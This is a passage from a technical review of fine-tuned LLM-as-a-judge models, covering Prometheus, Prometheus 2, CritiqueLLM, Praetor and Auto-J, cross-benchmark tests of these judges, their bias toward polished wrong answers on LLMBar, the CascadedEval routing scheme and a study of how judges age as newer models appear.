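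JudgeLM-33B, which was trained on GPT-4's judgments, scored 75.2% on PandaLM's human-labelled test, while GPT-4 scored 66.5%. It may have done better partly because it was more consistent. On JudgeLM's own test, the 33B judge kept the same verdict 91.4% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. If changed verdicts were scored as ties, as in PandaLM, GPT-4 lost more points to them.

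### Prometheus: GPT-4 writes everything but the first rubrics

PandaLM and JudgeLM judge overall quality, but users often care about something more specific. The answer about yeast and gluten in the bread example is accurate, yet a teacher of six-year-olds might reject it. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts a rubric in the prompt. The rubric describes one quality, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to a boss, and defines each score from 1 to 5. A user can change the standard by writing a new rubric, without retraining the judge.

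To train on many rubrics, the team built the Feedback Collection in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 read four of these at a time, invented new ones and reworded them, until there were 1,000.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, or 20,000 in total.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer that deserves a 5, and five responses meant to deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with feedback on each. This gave 100,000 responses.

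In this dataset, a response's score is the one GPT-4 was told to aim for when writing it, but GPT-4 doesn't always produce a response that merits that score. When the team had GPT-4 grade responses made in the same way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only 0.74, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus-13B. Prometheus-13B can't have learned this from GPT-4's grading, which was less accurate. It probably learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes a deliberately weak answer, and real weak answers may look different.

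Kim and colleagues tested the value of each part by training 7B judges without it. The table gives Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores. Feedback Bench was made by the same process as the training data, and the version used here has new rubrics. Vicuna Bench uses ordinary questions with answers from four chatbots.

| Training | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.847 | 0.457 |
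| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |
| Without the written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |

The rubric helps on both tests, but a judge that was never given it still reached 0.745 on Feedback Bench. It could often predict the intended score, perhaps because the instruction hinted at the criterion or because the weak responses were weak in every way. Doing well on this test is therefore poor evidence that a judge follows the rubric.

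GPT-4 supplied the reference scores for most tests of Prometheus's scoring. People scored only 45 responses, none about code or mathematics. On these, Prometheus-13B's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.882. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the two correlations are statistically indistinguishable.

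Two larger tests contain human preferences between pairs of answers. Prometheus-13B scored each answer separately and chose the one with the higher score. It matched people on 57.7% of the MT-Bench pairs, compared with 52.3% for its base model and 63.9% for its teacher, GPT-4. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it matched them on 79.2%, compared with 73.8% for the base model and 88.7% for GPT-4.

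### Prometheus 2: two judges averaged into one

Prometheus could compare two answers only indirectly. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) wanted one judge that could both score answers and compare them. They formed all ten possible pairs from the five responses to each instruction and marked the response with the higher intended score in each pair as better. GPT-4 then wrote feedback comparing the two, which produced 200,000 comparisons. As with X-Eval's templates, the scores already implied every verdict in these comparisons.

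The obvious next step is to train one model on both datasets. The team instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on scores and one on comparisons, and merged them. In the simplest version, each parameter of the final model is a weighted average of the matching parameters in the two judges:

θ = αθₛ + (1 − α)θ꜀

Here θₛ is the scoring judge's parameters, θ꜀ is the comparison judge's parameters, and α is the weight given to the scoring judge in the average. If a parameter is 0.20 in the scoring judge and 0.60 in the comparison judge, and α is 0.5, it becomes 0.40 in the merged judge. Merging needs no further training. The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of each judge's changes to the base model and enlarges the rest before averaging.

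Kim and colleagues compared merging with joint training on two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The scoring columns show average correlations with GPT-4's scores, and the comparison columns show average accuracy against human verdicts.

| Training | Mistral: scoring | Mistral: comparison | Mixtral: scoring | Mixtral: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
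| Only the format tested | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Both formats together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Merging gave the best average in every column. Joint training lowered the scoring results but made almost no difference to comparisons. The merged Mistral judge's average of 0.624 may be slightly too high, because it includes a score of 0.659 on the FLASK test, while the score in the main results is 0.617. With the lower figure, the average is 0.610, which is still well ahead.

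To test whether averaging any two models would help, Kim and colleagues also merged pairs of judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. Average performance fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.517 for scoring and from 72.6% to 72.2% for comparisons. The gain therefore seems to come from combining the formats, although they acknowledge that they can't fully explain why merging works.

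FLASK is the only scoring test with human labels. The Mixtral judge's correlation with human scores on it was 0.555, up from 0.449 for the original Prometheus-13B but below GPT-4's 0.679. All the labels in Preference Bench, the in-domain comparison test, come from GPT-4's intended scores. The merged Mistral judge scored 93.3% on that test and a newer GPT-4 scored 85.5%, but GPT-4 scored higher on the three comparison tests with human labels.

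### Why mixing formats helped X-Eval

Liu and colleagues got X-Eval's best average by training it on all four formats together. This seems to contradict the scoring results of Prometheus 2, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

One difference is that X-Eval gives short answers, while Prometheus 2 writes a paragraph before each verdict, so most of its training loss comes from the wording of that paragraph. Feedback on one response reads differently from a comparison of two, and joint training included twice as many comparisons as scores, so the model may have learned to write comparisons at the expense of scoring.

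Model size may also explain part of the difference. X-Eval's base model was about a ninth the size of Mistral-7B and weak at judging, so training in any format could help it. But size can't be the whole explanation, because joint training harmed scoring less in Mixtral, which is larger than Mistral-7B.

The labels also come from different sources. X-Eval's tests measure agreement with people, whereas the loss from joint training in Prometheus 2 appeared only on tests that measure agreement with GPT-4. Prometheus 2 showed no clear loss on the human-labelled comparisons, so joint training may have made the judge less like GPT-4, its teacher, without making it a worse judge.

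The baselines also differ. Liu and colleagues removed one format at a time from a mixture of four, whereas Kim and colleagues compared a mixture of two with models trained on each format alone. Training Mistral on equal numbers of scores and comparisons, once with written feedback and once with only the verdicts, would show how much the feedback matters. Testing both versions against human scores would separate the effect of the labels.

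### CritiqueLLM: the case against asking GPT-4 directly

Developers usually get labels from GPT-4 by simply showing it an answer and asking for a judgment. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) argue in *CritiqueLLM* that GPT-4 then tends to write general remarks that would fit many answers. Judges trained on these remarks have trouble telling a good answer from a slightly worse one, especially without a reference answer.

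Their alternative still uses GPT-4, but starts from the setting in which its critiques are most specific:

1. GPT-4 answers each question, and people check the answer and correct it if necessary. This becomes the reference.
2. GPT-4 scores other models' answers with the reference in view.
3. One prompt has GPT-4 combine the critiques of two answers into a comparison. Another has it remove mentions of the reference but keep the details.
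4. The two prompts, used in either order, both lead to comparisons without a reference. The team discards a pair if the two routes give different verdicts, which happened for 7.7% of the data.

For example, if an event is dated 1969 in the reference and 1972 in the answer, the final critique can mark the year as wrong without mentioning a reference. This makes the critique specific, but the judge may not know the year. Training it to make such corrections from memory could encourage it to invent them.

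The benchmark results are consistent with that concern but don't prove it. Ke and colleagues trained CritiqueLLM, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 36,000 examples and tested it against human labels on three benchmarks. On AlignBench, a Chinese test, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.555 with a reference answer to 0.366 without one. GPT-4's fell less, from 0.629 to 0.523. When ChatGPT revised its own answers using CritiqueLLM's critiques, GPT-4 rated the new answers higher overall but lower in logic and mathematics. The team found misleading remarks about reasoning among the critiques' errors.

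Ke and colleagues have limited direct evidence against the usual method. They trained a second judge on labels from direct prompting and compared the two judges' critiques on 100 items. GPT-4 chose the better critique and people checked its choices, which favoured the new method. The experiment supports the claim that direct prompting produces worse critiques but leaves open whether it also produces worse verdicts, because Ke and colleagues don't report how well the second judge's verdicts agreed with human labels.

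Training on explanations improved the judge's verdicts. Without them, its agreement with people on AlignBench comparisons fell from 70.6% to 60.2% when it had reference answers, and from 58.8% to 51.6% when it did not.

### Praetor: several teachers and more filtering

By 2025, developers could use several strong models instead of one. In *Praetor*, Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 947,000 judgments in Chinese and English, about three quarters of them comparisons. They added 300,000 general instruction examples and used the combined data to train Praetor, a 7-billion-parameter judge based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

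Twelve models wrote the responses. Two models, GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5, then judged each example, and the team kept it only if their scores agreed. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, filtered the questions and responses, checked the criteria, and checked that the critique supported the verdict. People scored a sample of 100 items for each part of the data, such as questions or critiques, averaging 2.75 out of 3. This is reassuring about the sample, but 100 critiques are about 0.01% of the dataset, and models did nearly all the filtering.

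GLM-4-Air wrote separate criteria for each question. Earlier datasets often used the same criteria for a whole type of task, which can be a poor fit for some questions. Factual accuracy matters in an essay on the state of AI, for example, but much less in a poem. During training, Leng and colleagues randomly included or left out the criteria and the reference answer, so that users can supply either, both or neither. This extends JudgeLM's third treatment. When the prompt contains no criteria, Praetor writes its own.

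The next table shows the effect of changing the training data. A comparison counts as agreement only if the judge picks the labelled answer in both orders.

| Training data | Scoring (correlation) | Consistency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.76 | 82.2% | 65.7% |
| No quality filtering | 0.70 | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| Same criteria for each type of task | 0.73 | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| No general instruction data | 0.72 | 80.3% | 63.5% |
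| No swapped comparisons | 0.75 | 74.1% | 60.7% |

The team used the same amount of data with and without filtering, so data quantity doesn't explain the difference. Filtering had the largest effect on scoring, while swapping mattered most for comparisons, as it had for JudgeLM's consistency.

These averages mostly measure agreement with other models. Only one of the five scoring tests, LLMEval, has human labels, which came from crowd workers. Praetor's correlation with those labels was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for its base model and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI. Only two of the six comparison tests have human labels, and these two are Chinese and English versions of the same 1,392 pairs. The table shows agreement on every comparison test except JudgeBench, which concerns correct answers rather than preferences.

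| Comparison test | Source of labels | Qwen2.5-7B | Praetor | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praetor's own test | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 | 49.0% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| AlignBench | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.9% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Preference Bench | GPT-4 | 80.7% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Auto-J, Chinese | People | 42.5% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Auto-J, English | People | 40.8% | 55.9% | 59.1% |

Training improved the base model on every test, including those with human labels. But Praetor's only clear lead over GPT-4o mini was on its own test, for which one of its teachers, DeepSeek-V2.5, helped supply the labels. The test's builders also kept only items on which two models agreed, much as they had filtered the training data. Part of the benefit of filtering may come from making the training data more like the test. Separate results on the human-labelled tests for the model trained on unfiltered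 data would show how much filtering helps when people supply the labels.

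## Four fine-tuned judges tested on one another's tasks

The developers of PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus each relied heavily on a test they had made themselves. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, first released in 2024, Huang and colleagues ran these three judges and a fourth, Auto-J, on one another's tests and compared them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tested whether the judges prefer answers that merely look good and whether they respond to new instructions.

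### Auto-J

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, wanted one judge, Auto-J, that could both compare answers and grade them singly. They sorted public preference data into 58 kinds of request, such as planning an event or writing an email, and wrote 332 criteria for judging them. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers with these criteria, and the team kept only the 3,436 comparisons whose verdict matched the human label already in the data. For another 960 single answers, GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, then merged them and gave a score. People had no part in those scores, although Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's labels as human.

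Auto-J has 13 billion parameters. Li and colleagues left the criteria out of its training prompts because early versions trained with the criteria often just paraphrased them.

Auto-J's test contains 1,392 pairs of responses with human verdicts. A judge gets credit only if it matches the human verdict with the responses shown in both orders, so random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would score about 11%. In Li and colleagues' own results, Auto-J scored 54.8% and GPT-4 scored 61.9%.

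### Scores on one another's tests

The table shows each judge's agreement with each test's labels. The Prometheus column gives Pearson correlations on the part of the test with familiar rubrics, and the other columns give percentages.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | GPT-4 | People | People | GPT-4 | People |
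| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus-13B, both answers at once | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – | – |
| Prometheus-13B, one answer at a time | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 | – |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 | 66.9 |

Prometheus was trained only to score one answer at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it score two together, it matched 24.6% of the labels on JudgeLM's test, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three verdicts. It probably often failed to produce two usable scores, though the team doesn't report how often.

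Grading each answer separately raised the result to 54.2%. Ties may account for part of the remaining gap, because two answers often get the same score on a five-point scale. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, found that Prometheus-13B gave both answers the same score in 40% of ordinary pairs. People called only 105 of the 999 pairs in PandaLM's test a tie, so a judge that tied 40% of them could score at most about 70%.

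Judges did much better on a new test when its format was familiar. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM almost matched PandaLM, and Auto-J beat both. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained only on comparisons, were much weaker at scoring single answers, with correlations of about 0.4. Auto-J reached 0.614 after training on only 960 single answers. A small amount of training in a second format may therefore help a lot, although Auto-J is also larger and has a newer base model.

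MT-Bench was new to all four judges because it contains multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 led the best of them by almost 12 points.

### Prometheus's lead over GPT-4

On its own test, Prometheus has a correlation of 0.864 with the labels, compared with 0.742 for GPT-4. The labels are the target scores for the answers GPT-4 wrote, so Prometheus may have scored higher only because it learned to recognise GPT-4's deliberately weak writing.

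Another result from Huang and colleagues makes this explanation more likely. They trained DeBERTa, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, on Prometheus's data. It reached 0.835, also well above GPT-4, despite being about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter judge. It is hard to believe that a model this small is better than GPT-4 at judging writing.

GPT-4 beat PandaLM by 6.8 points and Auto-J by 3.3 on those judges' own tests, the only two with human labels. GPT-4 was also more accurate than JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test, although an earlier version of GPT-4 generated those labels and the newer version's judgments differed from about 16% of them. The claim that fine-tuned judges surpass GPT-4 on their own tests therefore depends almost entirely on Prometheus.

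### Wrong answers that look better

To test for surface bias, Huang and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that Zeng and colleagues built so that one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Its largest part, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. Zeng and colleagues made them in five steps:

1. They took an instruction, such as one asking for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4.
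2. They searched the same dataset for an instruction that was similar but different enough to need another answer, such as how to calculate the surface area of a cube.
3. A weak model answered the first instruction. The dataset's own answer to the second, usually from a stronger writer, became the wrong answer.
4. ChatGPT judged the pair eight times, using four prompts and both orders. The team dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right.
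5. The researchers checked what was left and corrected it where necessary.

In the cube example, the weak model's answer was 144, which the researchers changed to the correct 96. The other answer, which is the wrong choice, explains the formula fluently but never gives the number. People have little trouble with such pairs. Two researchers who hadn't seen the labels agreed on 57 of 60 pairs from the misleading parts of LLMBar.

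The table gives accuracy on all five parts of LLMBar. GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction in GPTInst and a plausible but unhelpful answer in GPTOut. The researchers made the pairs in Manual by hand. The figures for ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B, which were not trained as judges, come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Part of LLMBar | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-4 |
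|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.0% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 29.3% | 25.5% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 37.0% | 30.4% | 75.0% |

A judge that guessed at random between two answers would be right half the time. All four fine-tuned judges score at least six standard errors below that on Neighbor, so chance can't explain their scores. The judges are responding to a real difference between the answers, but it usually leads them to pick the wrong one. Reversing every one of PandaLM's verdicts would give an accuracy of 83.5%.

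Zeng and colleagues chose the pairs in a way that makes the scores lower than they would be in ordinary use. If the more polished answer is right in 80% of everyday pairs, a judge that always picks it scores 80% on those pairs but zero on a set containing only the other 20%. Neighbor is close to such a set for any judge that tends to pick the same answers as ChatGPT, because the team removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT got right.

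ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B did just as badly on Neighbor without judge training, so the results also don't show that the training caused the bias. Huang and colleagues could have checked whether it did by testing the judges' base models. The ordinary pairs, which nobody selected to be misleading, are better evidence against the fine-tuned judges. All four trailed ChatGPT on those pairs by at least nine points.

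Two of the figures need caution:

- Huang and colleagues attribute the last column to GPT-4-1106, but all five numbers are identical to those Zeng and colleagues published for an earlier version, GPT-4-0613. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested GPT-4-1106 with their own prompt, and it scored only 37.3% on Neighbor. The prompt matters a great deal. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4-0613 from 64.2% to 78.7% by adding a few rules, such as putting the instruction first.
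- Prometheus had to compare two answers in one prompt, a format it hadn't learned. When Zeng and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter version grade answers separately and counted ties as half right, it scored 45.5% on Neighbor, or 54.9% with a reference answer from GPT-4. Much of its low score in the table is probably a format failure.

Training can at least partly change the preference for polish. Zhou and colleagues took 20,000 of JudgeLM's training examples and paired good answers with answers to similar but different instructions. A judge trained with these extra pairs scored 65.7% on Neighbor, up from 25.0%, and lost only 2.5 points on ordinary pairs. But the new pairs were made in almost the same way as Neighbor's. The judge still scored only 39.1% on Manual, and its score on GPTOut fell from 48.9% to 39.4%. It seems to have learned to spot answers to the wrong question more than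 to ignore polish.

Another of their experiments suggests that the preference begins before any judge training. They scored the answers with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, then subtracted the scores from a similar model without instruction tuning. The second model's scores mostly reflect how fluent a text is. Accuracy on Neighbor rose from 43.3% to 72.8%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed.

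*OffsetBias* (2024) also reports that both proprietary and fine-tuned judges often prefer misleading wrong answers, and that adding suitable examples to the training data helps. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, was highly susceptible to several of them.

### Prompts that name one quality

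Users sometimes want a verdict on a single quality, such as factual accuracy. Huang and colleagues gave Auto-J and Prometheus their usual prompts and then versions that named the quality. HaluEval tests whether a judge can detect invented facts, ToxicChat whether it can detect toxic messages, and SALAD-Bench whether it can pick the safer of two answers.

| Test | Auto-J, usual prompt | Auto-J, quality named | Prometheus-7B, usual prompt | Prometheus-7B, quality named | GPT-4 |
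|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 59.6% | 58.3% | 48.9% | 47.9% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5% | 53.1% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 72.0% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 64.5% | 63.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat | 87.7% | 87.4% | 81.2% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| SALAD-Bench | 71.8% | 86.9% | – | – | 98.8% |

In the first four rows, naming the quality made no difference or made the verdicts slightly worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions. Auto-J's 15-point gain in the last row doesn't fit that conclusion.

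The prompts may explain the exception. For HaluEval and ToxicChat, Auto-J's prompt gained only a few words, such as "about factuality". For SALAD-Bench, it spelled out what makes an answer unsafe, including insults, threats and profanity. Auto-J may be able to use a definition even though adding a few words has no effect. Running the other tests with equally full definitions would show whether this is the reason.

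Prometheus's result is more surprising, since it was trained on prompts with a rubric for one quality. But the prompts that Huang and colleagues print for it lack the reference answer that its training prompts included.

### Worked examples and written reasoning

Two common ways to improve a general model's answers are to show it a few solved examples and to ask it to reason before answering. The table shows how they affected accuracy on PandaLM's test.

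| Judge | Usual prompt | Reasoning first | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.2% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.2% | – | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 64.9% |

None of the fine-tuned judges improved, and JudgeLM fell from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test when its prompt included examples. The team didn't test reasoning separately for Auto-J because its usual prompt already asks for it. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output even when asked to reason first, so their results in the middle column don't show whether reasoning would have helped them.

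Huang and colleagues write that both methods improved the general models by a large margin, but on this test their figures support this only for GPT-3.5. Reasoning raised GPT-4's score by 1.3 points, and examples lowered it by almost 11.

For the version published in 2025, Huang and colleagues trained judges to write their reasoning before the score. A judge trained on only the scores in JudgeLM's data reached 82.7% on JudgeLM's test and 85.6% on SALAD-Bench. Putting the original explanations before the scores gave 82.3% and 75.2%. Using explanations written by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave 78.0% and 72.4%. Because o1-preview was given the score before it wrote each explanation, its explanations may justify a score without showing how to reach it.

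These results conflict with those for CritiqueLLM and PandaLM, which both did much worse when trained without explanations. Auto-J falls in between, since a version that Li and colleagues trained on verdicts alone agreed with people on 55.0% of their test, compared with 54.8% for the full judge. Training on explanations doesn't reliably make a judge's verdicts more accurate, though the explanations do let a user check them.

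### Are fine-tuned judges just classifiers?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on one task turns a language model into one, which would explain why the judges handle new formats and instructions so badly. To test the idea, they trained three new models on each judge's data:

- Vicuna-7B, writing its verdict as text in the usual way.
- Vicuna-7B with its text output replaced by a new layer that can only give a label or a number.
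- DeBERTa, also limited to a label or a number.

| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

The ability to write text made almost no difference to accuracy, and neither did model size on three of the four tests. The exception is Auto-J's test, where many items exceed DeBERTa's 512-token limit. DeBERTa also fell behind on PandaLM's test when measured by F1, which probably gives rare verdicts such as ties more weight than accuracy does. It scored 51.8, compared with 60.8 for the Vicuna model that writes text.

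The three models also gave very similar verdicts. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score was 83 to 85 between any two of them, but only 64 to 65 between any of them and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another and about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

Some agreement is inevitable, because all three models learned to predict the same labels. If two judges, A and B, depart from the labels L in unrelated ways, their expected correlation is

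r(A, B) = r(A, L) × r(B, L)

For DeBERTa and the Vicuna model that writes text, the formula gives 0.835 × 0.826, or 0.69. The actual figure is 0.954, so the two must make many of the same errors. For that Vicuna model and GPT-4, the formula gives 0.61 and the actual figure is 0.63, so their errors are almost unrelated. If the shared errors came from mislabeled answers, GPT-4 should have made many of them too. The trained models have probably picked up the same patterns from the training data, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

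These results are good evidence that a judge can score well on its own test without the broader abilities of a language model, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning destroys those abilities. The team didn't run the base models on the same tests, and some of them were already poor at following instructions. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, for example, usually failed to produce a pair of scores before it was trained as a judge.

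The experiments also can't separate the effects of fine-tuning in general from those of fine-tuning on a single format. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus each learned one format, while Auto-J learned two and was the most adaptable of the four. Huang and colleagues point out that the usual advice for instruction tuning is to vary the data, and that judge builders had done the opposite. All four base models date from 2023, so the results can't show how a stronger model would respond to the same training.

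A model doesn't have to generate text to prefer polished answers. DeBERTa, which doesn't generate text, did better than the four judges on the misleading parts of LLMBar, so the 2024 version suggests that surface bias comes from learning to generate fluent text. But DeBERTa scored only 26.9% on Neighbor, one of those parts, so it shared most of the bias. The published version leaves that result out.

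A classifier can still judge new kinds of material. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model, similar in type to DeBERTa, trained to decide whether an answer is correct given a reference. It matched or beat general judges up to 70 times its size and still performed well on tasks outside its training data. However, it always answers the same question, so it avoids the problem that Prometheus had with comparisons.

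*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) tested a similar classifier that decides whether a chatbot's answer is safe. On unfamiliar data, the classifier beat several much larger safety judges but not the strongest. The labels were noisy, and agreement between judges was only 0.232 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

### CascadedEval: sending doubtful cases to GPT-4

In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues proposed keeping the fine-tuned judge for cases it is sure about and sending the rest to GPT-4. They call this CascadedEval. It needs a measure of confidence, for which they use entropy, or how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

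H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the judgment, and pₜ(v) is the probability the judge gives to token v at position t. Lower entropy, H, means higher confidence. For a single-token judgment, H is 0.20 if the judge splits its probability 95% to 5% between two verdicts, and 0.69 if the split is even.

The method has four steps:

1. The fine-tuned judge evaluates every item, and the team calculates its entropy.
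2. They subtract the base model's entropy for the same judgment, so that the result reflects the confidence added by judge training.
3. GPT-4 re-evaluates the less confident half.
4. The fine-tuned judge's verdicts stand for the other half.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B alone | 82.8% | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 69.7% |
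| JudgeLM-7B with GPT-4 | 96.4% | 84.5% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8% | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 78.9% |

The combination came within 1.4 points of GPT-4 for half of GPT-4's fees. Sending a random half to GPT-4 should average 74.3%, midway between the two judges, so choosing by confidence added about three points. The second step seems unnecessary, because when Huang and colleagues compared ways of choosing JudgeLM's confident half, selecting by plain entropy gave more accurate verdicts on two of the four tests and slightly less accurate ones on the other two.

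The method still sends half the material to an outside company, so it only partly solves the privacy and repeatability problems that lead people to build their own judges. It may also miss surface bias, because a judge that reliably prefers polished answers can be confident when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on LLMBar.

The published version drops CascadedEval and says the team had no time to present a solution. It adds results for DeepSeek-V3, an open general model, which scored 76.0% on PandaLM's test and 57.0% on Auto-J's, both slightly above GPT-4. By 2025, then, a developer could match GPT-4 on these two tests without sending any material to OpenAI.

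## Fine-tuned judges on newer models, unseen questions and other languages

The 2024 cross-test showed that fine-tuned judges do badly on unfamiliar question formats. Even when the format stays the same, judges soon have to grade answers from newer models than the ones that wrote their training answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well judges perform when stronger models write the answers and when the questions are new.

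### How the shelf-life study worked

Singh and colleagues used 40,000 competition problems in mathematics and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro on subjects such as law and psychology, all with known answers. Nine general models answered each question 20 times. In mathematics, four models gave correct answers 17% to 26% of the time, and the other five 42% to 50%. The weaker group represents the models available when a developer trains a judge, and the stronger group represents later models. The split follows accuracy more than age, so Ministral 8B is in the weaker group although it came out slightly after Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the stronger one.

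Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the better model's style. The weak and strong sets contain the same questions. As in FARE's comparison tests, a verdict counted only if the judge picked the right answer with the two answers shown in either order.

GPT-4o, the teacher model, judged each training pair several times, and the known answer showed which of its judgments were right. The team then trained judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is ordinary instruction tuning on the right judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a right judgment y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻ of the same pair, with this loss:

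L = log(1 + e^(−βd)), where d = log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. With β at 0.1, making the right judgment ten times as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.49. The third method adds the SFT and DPO losses together.

### What each change cost

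Write A(T, E) for the accuracy of a judge trained on answers from group T and tested on answers from group E. The main measures are:

- Future-proofing: A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak). This is the change when an old judge meets stronger answers.
- Refresh advantage: A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong). This is the gain from training a new judge on stronger answers.
- Backward compatibility: A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak). This is the change on old answers when the new judge replaces the old one.
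- Question generalisation: accuracy on unseen questions minus accuracy on new answers to training questions.

The table gives the results for mathematics in percentage points, calculated from the team's accuracy figures. The last column is for judges trained and tested on strong answers.

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Question generalisation |
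|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −6.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |
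| Mistral Small 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −10.2 |

Every judge did worse on answers from stronger models. The trained judges lost 3.6 points on average, and the three base models, which had no judge training, lost 3.5. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges are not future-proof, but most of the loss may come from stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot, which would affect any judge.

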